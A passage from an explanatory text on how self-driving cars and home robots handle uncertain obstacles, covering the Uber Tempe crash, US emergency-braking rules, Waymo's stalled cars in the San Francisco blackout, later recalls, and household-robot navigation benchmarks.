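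The crash history of Uber's test cars doesn't supply the missing figure either. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The report gives no cause for these crashes, and drivers also rear-end cars that have stopped for good reasons, so it is unclear how many resulted from needless braking.

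Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times. If they had stopped for harmless "other" objects at an invented rate of one per mile, they would have made about 560,000 needless stops. Stopping gently from 45 mph and speeding up again adds about 10 seconds to a trip, not counting any wait. If one stop in 100,000 had led to a serious rear-end crash, the rule would have caused five or six such crashes. In the threshold formula from the hallway example, those crashes count toward D, the harm from a needless stop.

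Slowing down slightly would have disrupted the drive much less than stopping. If the car had slowed by 1 metre per second every second, starting 5.2 seconds before impact and continuing when the label changed, it would have been going about 36 mph instead of 43 when the real car recognized the emergency, with 28 metres left instead of 22. It could then have stopped within Uber's braking and jerk limits with about 2 metres to spare, so the situation would not have counted as an emergency and the hold on braking would never have started.

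If the object is harmless, slowing down this much and speeding up again delays the car by less than 2 seconds. The margin is only two metres, and braking slightly later would have used it up. Still, mild early braking gives the software more time to identify an object and the driver behind more time to react.

The car could also have been more selective about what it slowed for. Assuming that every unidentified object might walk into the road at 1.6 metres per second would bring back the problem from the crowded hall. Under that assumption, anything within about 8 metres of the car's lane could reach it in 5.2 seconds, including rubbish bins on the pavement. Measuring how objects move removes most of these false alarms. A bin that has stayed put while the car approached needs less caution than an object that has been moving towards the lane for two seconds, even if the software can't identify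 either.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made several changes to the way its cars handled unclear or dangerous situations:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
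- Uber first shortened the hold on emergency braking and then removed it. The car would now brake hard even if this could only reduce the force of a collision.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and the two companies agreed which system would take priority.

Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

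Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have identified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. But the new version also contained other changes, and it classified her correctly in the simulation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the car would have treated her if it had still failed to recognize her.

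Uber also told investigators that false alarms had not increased since it removed the hold. This is encouraging, because Uber had used the hold because it feared false alarms. However, the claim covers only speeds up to 25 mph. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. The slower car can wait much longer before deciding whether a hazard is real, so it should have fewer false alarms anyway.

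### How US rules test for needless braking

In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. In the final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA estimates that the requirement will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

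The rule also limits needless braking. Under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a system fails a false-activation test if it adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what the driver's own braking produces. One test uses a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by the test-equipment supplier 4activeSystems, the car passes between two vehicles outside its path.

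A limit of 0.25 g is about 2.5 metres per second squared. Gentle braking at 2.0 metres per second squared, starting 5.2 seconds before impact, could have stopped the Tempe car. A conventional car that braked that mildly for a steel plate would still pass. The rule therefore allows a car to slow down while its software is unsure, but penalizes the sudden braking that Uber feared.

Passing both tests does not show how often a car will brake needlessly on real roads, where it will meet many things other than steel plates and parked cars. The tests for missed hazards also use only a few known objects: a stand-in for another vehicle and mannequins of an adult and a child. None requires a car to brake for something it cannot identify, so a manufacturer could pass with software that ignores every other kind of object.

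False alarms matter more under this rule because it bars manufacturers from fitting a general off switch, with exceptions for police vehicles and certain modes, such as towing. Carmakers have objected to the rule as a whole. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the head of the carmakers' trade association as saying it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since the following month.

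The automatic emergency braking requirements are due to apply to most new vehicles from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. The proposal is still open for public comment, although NHTSA titled its announcement *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency says early tests found that 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. It is also asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

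Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially puzzling because the government is also speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking too. Regardless of the new deadline, NHTSA can already act against safety defects in cars on the road, and a tendency to brake hard for no reason could be such a defect.

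## Robotaxis that stopped to ask during the San Francisco blackout

Uber's software waited a second before braking, in case the danger wasn't real. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, programmed its cars to wait at some intersections for approval from a person in a remote office before driving on. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, many Waymo cars requested approval at the same time, and some stood in traffic until somebody answered.

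### Two rules for a dark signal

When a traffic light has no power, drivers should treat the intersection as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) says its cars do the same. Sometimes a car also sends a confirmation request to a remote assistance agent and waits while the agent checks that it is safe to cross and replies.

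The four-way stop is a default-permit rule, because the car may cross on its turn unless it detects a hazard. The confirmation request adds a default-deny rule for cases where the car is less sure. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout began, that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. That made sense for a small fleet, because crossing at the wrong moment could kill someone and a few agents could answer the cars quickly.

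Most requests that Waymo's cars send to remote agents don't delay the car. In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company says that an answer takes seconds on average and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. If a car loses its connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over. During the blackout, the agents were apparently still reachable but slow to answer, and some cars waited at the intersection rather than pulling over.

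### The afternoon and evening

Waymo's filing and the city's records give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume |
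| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problem cars |

The reports peaked after Waymo had suspended rides, probably because the suspension did not help cars already waiting at intersections. Cars returning to the depot also had to cross intersections with dark signals.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the outage area. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had at first refused to disclose how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets.

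Several accounts, including a hearing summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), misreported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The Voice of San Francisco points out that some cars stopped more than once. The average was almost two stops per car.

Each stop took two minutes or more, so together they lasted at least 53 hours. The total could be much higher, but Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Waymo noted in its filing that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been at most about 23 per 100 crossings, so the cars crossed most dark signals without a long wait.

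Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That is a fair description of the staffing and the late suspension. But the software also determined what a car did while nobody answered, and standing still at the intersection was a poor choice. Many of these cars were freezing in the strict sense, because they could have crossed safely in turn, as the fleet did thousands of times that day.

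### When the requests arrive together

On an ordinary day, robotaxis request help for unrelated reasons, such as a broken traffic light in Phoenix or a blocked lane in Los Angeles, so the requests are spread out. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help within the same hour.

A small calculation shows the effect. Its numbers are invented, because all seven companies that the senator's staff questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Suppose 12 agents can answer this kind of request and each answer takes half a minute on average. Together they can answer 24 requests a minute. In general, c agents who each need s minutes can answer c/s requests a minute. If requests arrive at an average rate λ below c/s, the queue keeps clearing. If λ is above it, the backlog after t minutes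 is about

(λ − c/s) × t,

which grows without limit for as long as the overload lasts.

| | Ordinary day | Busy day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 6 | 21.6 | 36 |
| Share of capacity | 25% | 90% | 150% |
| Average wait for an agent | Almost none | About 16 seconds | Grows by 30 seconds every minute |

Even on the busy day, at 90 percent of capacity, the average wait is only 16 seconds. If requests are independent and average 6 a minute, more than 24 will arrive in a single minute only about once in 300 years. An engineer who looked only at ordinary days would therefore have little warning of the blackout and could reasonably conclude that 12 agents were plenty.

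In the blackout column, the backlog grows by 12 cars a minute. If requests kept arriving at 36 a minute, 120 cars would be waiting after ten minutes and 720 after an hour. But a real fleet is finite, and waiting cars send no new requests, so the backlog eventually stops growing. If the 36 requests a minute come from 360 cars that each ask once per ten minutes of driving, the backlog levels off at about 120 cars, a third of the fleet, and each car alternates between ten minutes of driving and five minutes of standing still.

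Waymo's real figures suggest that its problem was more than a shortage of people. The company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. At half a minute per answer, 70 agents could handle 140 requests a minute. If all 7,000 crossings had happened in the three hours after 5 pm, each after one request, the agents would have had to answer only 39 a minute. So either answers took far longer than usual, or other requests kept the agents busy, or only some agents could take these requests. The last explanation is plausible because, according to the letter to the senator, Waymo sends each request only to agents with the right certification.

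Smith, a law professor, suggests another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Companies may be bad at sorting and assigning requests once there are more than they can handle, which can make delays keep growing. Photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering the oldest request first may then achieve nothing, because the car that receives the answer can't move until the one in front does.

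### Asking once for the whole area

The agents were in effect answering the same question hundreds of times, although a person needs to establish only once that the power is out in a neighbourhood. To fix this, Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can step in earlier.

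A regional answer is better than hiring more agents because the number of cars hardly matters. In the example, doubling the agents to 24 would raise capacity to 48 requests a minute and clear the queue, but the queue would return if a larger fleet or a larger blackout doubled the number of affected cars.

A wrong regional setting affects every car in the area, whereas an agent who wrongly confirms one crossing puts one car at risk. That wider risk seems acceptable for blackouts because each car still has to detect the dark signal, stop and wait its turn.

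Waymo could also limit how long a car waits. After a minute without an answer, say, the car could fall back on the four-way stop if its view is clear, or pull over if it isn't. It already pulls over when it loses its connection, and an answer that takes ten minutes is no more use to the traffic behind it. The weakness of a time limit is that it turns a default-deny rule into a default-permit one at the busiest moment, when the intersection may be chaotic. Pulling over is therefore the better fallback wherever there is room. (A home robot that asks its owner has a queue of one, but the owner may be asleep.)

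### What the stopped cars blocked

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice when software is unsure. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency prepared with its fire, police and emergency departments, shows how this can go wrong. It documents three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department during the blackout:

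- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for other units.
- A stalled car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- A car completely blocked Grant Avenue while a fire unit was on its way to another fire. Ten minutes after first calling Waymo's hotline, a dispatcher was still on hold.

The first case happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the queue probably doesn't explain it. The case is also hard to reconcile with Waymo's account that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours.

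Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Emergency calls from the public were about 40 percent above average that day, so the dispatchers were needed elsewhere. One city transit vehicle was stuck behind a Waymo for 41 minutes.

The agency reported 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In at least four of them, emergency workers moved a car. Waymo knew of only two such cases, and of 62 others in which its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved a car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The agency's counts are minimums, because staff put their emergency work ahead of record-keeping. The agency also acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

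Robotaxis have also blocked emergency crews when there was no blackout. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that cars run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, obstructed emergency workers and froze at intersections in August 2023. KQED reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026.

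In the threshold formula from the hallway example, D is the harm done by a needless stop. On a quiet street, that is a few seconds of a passenger's lost time. In a blackout, D rises with every other stopped car and every ambulance on the road, so a car should cross more readily when its turn comes. Waymo's cars instead requested confirmation more often.

In its letter, Waymo reports that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. That comparison covers only crashes, so it would not include a patient who gets worse while an ambulance waits behind an empty car.

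Smith objects to the industry's definition of a safe stop. In standards for self-driving cars, a *minimal risk condition* is the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith wants the definition to include a minimum level of safety, so that a car pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, does not automatically qualify.

### Cars that should have stayed where they were

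A general rule to keep moving would be no better. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then set off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres). It should have stayed where it was until someone had checked underneath it, even if that delayed traffic.

Asking a person doesn't guarantee the right decision either. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo without passengers that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

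In this case, the car's first response was correct, and asking for confirmation made things worse. Waymo's cars can reject an agent's advice, but this one accepted it. A more cautious design would let an agent add restrictions but not remove one that the car can verify with its own cameras.

Some cars set off too early for other reasons. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus could drive on before the bus switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

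On freeways, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) lists six cases in the Phoenix area in April and seven cars that drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco on 18 May. In its June recall notice, Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or may have put so much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards that it drove into a closed construction zone.

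The problem continued after that recall. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city. It also issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

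One of the November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no resulting collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other recall concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

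An incident with the highway patrol also contributed to the freeway ban. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that officers sometimes create a gap in traffic by weaving slowly across all the lanes. Drivers who have never seen this usually stay behind the police car, but a Waymo tried to pass it.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar situations

None of these incidents clearly involved an unrecognized object like the one the laundry robot met in the hallway. In most, the car could probably identify the things around it but did not respond correctly to what they meant together.

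| Incident | What was missing | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals in the blackout | Confirmation that the car could cross (unverified fact) | Waited too long |
| School bus, 12 January | The correct answer about the bus's signals (unverified fact) | Moved too soon |
| Freeway construction zones | Recognition of the closure, or the right priority (unfamiliar situation) | Kept driving |
| Police slowing all lanes | The meaning of the manoeuvre (unfamiliar situation) | Tried to pass |
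| Officer hidden from view | A continuing instruction (unfamiliar situation) | Failed to stay stopped |
| Cruise dragging | Protection for a person under the car (missed person) | Moved off |

The freeway cases come closest to a recognition failure, but the software may have failed to recognize a whole construction zone rather than the ordinary cones and signs in it. A similar problem allowed activists to disable robotaxis in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The cars presumably recognize cones, since they drive around them every day, but the hood is an unusual place for one. The tactic also shows that anyone who learns what makes a default-deny robot stop can stop it on purpose.

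A car may also have to act without knowing how deep the water on a road is. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, even though the water could be too deep to cross. The software had detected the flood, but it needed either the depth or a rule to stop when the depth was unknown.

So a rule that treats every unrecognized object as a person would have done little in most of these cases. It would not have made the cars stay behind the police or move out of the ambulance's way.

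### What regulators require of a stalled robotaxi

California adopted new rules in April 2026, four months after the blackout. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main duties. Companies must respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an emergency zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The DMV can also restrict where a company drives or how many cars it uses. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the whole permit.

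These duties directly address the 53-minute phone call. They are less certain to clear the road, because a car ordered to leave may be stuck behind another car or waiting for an answer itself.

Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. According to the Assembly's overview, the term covers a car that stops in a live lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or a person drives it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes, receives an answer and drives on does not count. Under this definition, more than 96 percent of Waymo's long stops during the blackout would not require a report. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its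 regular reports, and San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such claims.

Texas takes a lighter approach. Since 28 May 2026, companies that run driverless cars commercially have needed state authorization, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). They must give the state police a plan for how emergency workers should deal with the cars. Each car must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, defines that condition as "a stable and stopped condition", the kind of definition that Smith wants to tighten.

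The Texas motor vehicle department can suspend an authorization over missing paperwork, but it needs evidence of a risk of serious bodily injury to act on how a car drives, according to TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026). A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes might meet that standard, but one that holds up a bus for 41 minutes probably would not. Local police could still cite the company for the bus delay if the car had broken a traffic law.

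## Household robots that vary their caution by obstacle

A robotaxi at a dark signal can only cross or wait, but a household robot passing an obstacle in a kitchen can also slow down or leave more room. *Graded caution* means setting clearance and speed by what an obstacle probably is, instead of assuming the same worst case for everything. A robot might pass a cardboard box closely at normal speed, but pass a baby slowly with half a metre to spare. If this worked, it would avoid most of the stops that a factory scanner's rule would cause in a home and still protect the people who live there.

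### A kitchen test in which only the obstacle changes

Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, tested whether current robot software does this. Their benchmark, OSMA-Bench, consists of 625 simulated trips through kitchens, such as from the fridge to the coffee machine, with one of 18 obstacles near the route. The obstacles fall into three tiers:

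- **Living (high caution):** an adult, a boy, a girl, a baby, a dog and a cat
- **Fragile (moderate):** wine, water, hot chocolate, a vase, a plant pot and a table lamp
- **Robust (low):** a trash bin, a delivery box, a cushion, a cardboard box, a wooden crate and a bag

There are 35 settings, with seven routes in each of five kitchens. Within a setting, every obstacle stands in the same spot, so a difference in how the robot moves should come from what the obstacle is, although size still has some influence because a larger obstacle leaves a narrower passage. The obstacles don't move.

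The researchers take seven measurements on each trip. One is the smallest gap between robot and obstacle, and the other six are the average and peak values of speed, acceleration and jerk, each divided by the distance to the obstacle, while the robot is within 1.25 metres of it. They divide by distance because the same speed is riskier close up. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has a ratio of 0.5 at a distance of 1 metre and 1.0 at half a metre, where it could cover the gap in one second.

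The *Semantic Sensitivity Index* then checks whether the measurements follow the order of the tiers. Here is an invented example for one setting and two of the seven measurements:

| | Robust | Fragile | Living | Pairs in the right order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 0.40 m | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| Average speed ÷ distance | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 1 |

The score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. The robot leaves more room for the vase than for the baby, so one of the three pairs of gaps is in the wrong order and the score is (2 − 1)/3. The average over both rows is 0.67. The full index averages all seven measurements over the 35 settings. It runs from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for a completely correct one. A robot that ignores what the obstacle is should score about 0.

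The index measures only the order of the gaps, so a robot that leaves 30, 31 and 32 centimetres for the three tiers gets the full score for its gaps, although the 2 extra centimetres do little to protect a baby.

### Good rankings that do not reach the wheels

The team tested two kinds of model. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. A *vision-language model* produces text, so it needs other software to move the robot. The team connected eight vision-language models in two ways. In the first, the model picks the next point to drive to from numbered points on an image. In the second, it writes a short program that sets a clearance and a speed for each obstacle, and a conventional planner finds the path.

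| How the software controls the robot | Models | Successful trips without a collision | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct motor commands | 4 | 41–58% | −0.60 to −0.26 |
| Picking points on an image | 8 | 78–90% | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Writing a program | 8 | 95–99.5% | 0.17 to 0.49 |

The percentages count only trips that reached the goal. A negative score means that a robot was less careful around living things than around boxes. The models with negative scores in the first row probably just ignored what the obstacle was, because they scored between −0.05 and −0.02 over all trips. The first-row scores are based only on trips that all four models completed without a collision, which left 6 of the 35 settings.

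Telling such a model to be careful did not help. The model with the most collision-free trips reached its goal without touching the obstacle 38.7 percent of the time when the instruction gave only the destination, and 34.7 percent of the time when the instruction also named the obstacle and told the robot to slow to half speed and keep a wider distance.

The models seem able to distinguish which obstacles need more care. Bae and colleagues asked the vision-language model inside one of the direct-control systems for suitable clearances and speeds. Its answers scored 0.57 on a version of the index for requested values, whereas the robot's motion scored below zero.

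### A slow zone that the robot never entered

To find the cause, the researchers examined programs written by Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model. When they asked it only for a clearance and a speed in each scene, it scored 0.98. When it had to write the whole program, the values in the program scored 0.45 and the robot's motion scored 0.38.

They first used separate requests for the numbers and the program. The numbers improved to 0.97, but the motion reached only 0.39 because of the geometry of the zones. Each program drew a no-go zone around the obstacle and a slow zone in which the robot had to reduce its speed. On average, the original programs set a clearance of about 40 centimetres and a slow zone with a radius of 30 centimetres. The planner kept the centre of the robot about 36 centimetres outside the no-go zone, or 76 centimetres from the obstacle, so the robot never came near the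 slow zone. In 65 percent of trips, the program had put the slow zone around a different object.

A three-step version fixed this. The model chose a clearance, then a speed and a slow zone to go with that clearance, and then wrote the program. In 59 percent of trips, the slow zone it chose was large enough to reach the robot's path, and the software enlarged it in the rest. The index rose from 0.38 to 0.58. These are the averages for trips that every version completed without a collision:

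| | Living | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed ÷ distance, original version | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Speed ÷ distance, three steps | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Clearance requested, three steps | 51 cm | 36 cm | 29 cm |
| Clearance kept, three steps | 41 cm | 54 cm | 31 cm |

For a given distance, the robot now passed living obstacles at roughly half the speed. Its clearances were less reassuring. On average, it left living obstacles 10 centimetres less room than the model had specified, and less room than it left fragile objects. Much of this is due to the furniture, because four of the six fragile objects stand on a table, and the planner keeps clear of the table whatever is on it. Without those four, the clearances followed the intended order in 62 percent of settings. The planner also looks for the shortest path, so nothing makes it leave more room than it must.

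### What the slower passes cost

The share of trips that reached the goal fell from 99.5 to 96.5 percent. All 22 failures involved a living obstacle and a requested speed of 20 percent of normal or less. About one in nine of the benchmark's 205 trips past living obstacles failed.

In 17 of the 22 failed trips, the robot ran out of time without touching anything. It still had a permitted path, but its commanded speed was too low to make progress along it. This looks like freezing from the outside, although a frozen robot has ruled out every path. On average, the slow zone had a radius of 1.35 metres, and the robot ended the trip about half a metre from the obstacle. Doubling the time allowed for each stretch of the path made only 6 of the 22 trips succeed. No trip with a higher requested speed failed, so Bae and colleagues suggest a minimum speed.

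In the other five failures, the robot touched the obstacle during its slow pass. The success rates imply that it also touched the obstacle on 5 trips that reached the goal, for a total of 10 trips, compared with between 6 and 9 for the original version. The three-step robot was therefore more careful in the right order but did not touch the obstacle less often, although a contact at a fifth of normal speed is presumably gentler.

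The gain also depends on the model and the décor. With the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the three-step version improved the index from 0.33 to 0.44 but lowered the success rate from 96.8 to 89.4 percent. When the researchers changed only the colours and materials of the kitchen, 24 trips with the larger model went from success without a collision to failure, and 9 went the other way. All 24 involved a child, a baby, a dog or a cat.

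### Which tier for an unrecognized object?

OSMA-Bench has no tier for something the robot cannot identify. The program-writing models received a description of the objects in the scene, so their results show only how the software treats objects that have already been identified for it.

The tiers still help in thinking about the heap in the hallway, which the robot can pass with 40 centimetres to spare. Suppose the robot uses the clearances requested in the three-step version.

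If the robot places the heap in the top tier, it must leave 51 centimetres of clearance. It cannot pass, so it has to go through the kitchen or wait. This is right if the heap is a child, but if it is a coat, the robot has made a needless detour, and it will make another for every unfamiliar bag or box in a narrow place. Even where there is room to pass, the robot can slow down so much that it fails to finish the trip. At the benchmark's failure rate for living obstacles, a robot that passed 20 unrecognized objects a day would fail to finish about two trips a day. A minimum speed should prevent many of those failures, but not the detours.

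If the heap is placed in the bottom tier, the robot has to leave only 29 centimetres of clearance and drives past at about half its normal speed. This is a default-permit rule, so the robot would pass a crouching child it didn't recognize at the same distance and speed as a cushion.

The middle tier is meant for fragile objects such as vases, which break easily but don't move. If the robot puts the heap in this tier, the tier's 36 centimetres would let it through, and it would take care not to knock the heap, but it would make no allowance for the heap being a person who might stand up. The corridor calculation does allow for that, and it permits a speed of only 4 centimetres per second past a possible person at 40 centimetres.

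Averaging the tiers by probability is no better. Say the heap has a 1 percent chance of being alive, a 9 percent chance of being fragile and a 90 percent chance of being robust. The weighted average clearance is 30 centimetres, 1 more than for a cardboard box. The robot should compare the expected cost of each treatment instead. In this invented example, a needless detour costs 1:

| Treatment | Cost if living | Cost if fragile | Cost if robust |
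|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier (detour) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle tier (pass carefully) | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bottom tier (pass normally) | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |

The expected loss is 0.99 for the top tier, 10.09 for the middle tier and 11.8 for the bottom tier. The top tier's detour is the best choice by a wide margin, even though there is a 99 percent chance that the heap is lifeless.

How cautious the robot should be depends on the width of the hallway as well as on the heap, and narrow hallways are the difficult cases. Where the robot has plenty of room, treating the heap as a person delays it by only a few seconds. For instance, slowing from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second for 2 metres adds 4 seconds, which is acceptable for almost anything the robot fails to recognize.

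### What a second look changes

Before it turns back, the robot can edge sideways and look at the heap from another angle. Suppose that this look identifies a living thing as living 95 percent of the time and mistakes a lifeless object for a living one 5 percent of the time. If the verdict is "lifeless", the chance that the heap is alive drops from 1 in 100 to

0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 1 in 1,900.

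| Treatment | Expected cost before the look | After a "lifeless" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Middle tier | 10.09 | 0.62 |
| Bottom tier | 11.8 | 2.35 |

The middle tier now has the lowest expected penalty, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about whether the heap might break. Of 10,000 such heaps, 9,900 are lifeless, and the look reduces needless detours from 9,900 to 495. However, the robot also mistakes 5 of the 100 living ones for lifeless. If the penalty for failing to protect a living thing were 10,000 instead of 1,000, one look would not be enough and the robot should still take the detour. A second independent look with the same result would make passing the better choice again.

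This works only if the looks are independent, so more pictures from the same spot add almost no information. A thermal camera or a spoken question would add more because it can succeed where the first camera failed.

### Why the shape of the margin matters

Some places seem narrow only because of how the robot draws its safety margin. Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues tested this with a four-legged Spot robot in underground corridors (*Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, 2026). The robot's safety software uses nearby points detected by a laser scanner, without trying to recognize anything. The software changes the robot's planned speed and direction only as much as needed to keep every point outside a margin around the robot.

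Spot is much longer than it is wide, and a circular margin has to cover its length. With a margin of 0.8 metres around its centre, the robot needed a gap 1.6 metres wide whichever way it faced, and it got stuck between a door and a misplaced obstacle. The team then used an ellipse that extended 0.9 metres to the front and back and 0.45 metres to each side. The ellipse needs a gap of only 0.9 metres when the robot points straight ahead, and the robot got through.

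The circle contributed to the deadlock, but so did a fault in the route planner, which had put the robot's target inside the forbidden area. The planner made similar mistakes with the ellipse, but the robot recovered from them. The test covers only one robot at one passage, though the geometry applies to any long, narrow machine.

A better-shaped margin reduces false alarms even when the robot doesn't know what the obstacle is, but it helps less when the obstacle might be a person. The part of the margin that covers the robot's own body can follow the body's outline, but a child can approach from any side, so the allowance for the child's movement has to extend equally far in every direction. An engineer who narrows the whole margin to get the robot through doorways also removes some of that allowance.

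### Boundaries that depend on the situation

The tiers in OSMA-Bench apply to individual objects. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, also consider what an object means in its surroundings. For example, a robot can easily drive around a wet-floor sign, but the sign warns about the floor next to it. A row of traffic cones also marks the gaps between them as closed.

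Their system, CORE, works in three stages:

1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and writes rules such as "on the floor is safe" or "around the sign is unsafe". The rules can use four relations: on, near, around and between.
2. Other software finds the named things in the image and marks the safe and unsafe areas on a floor grid.
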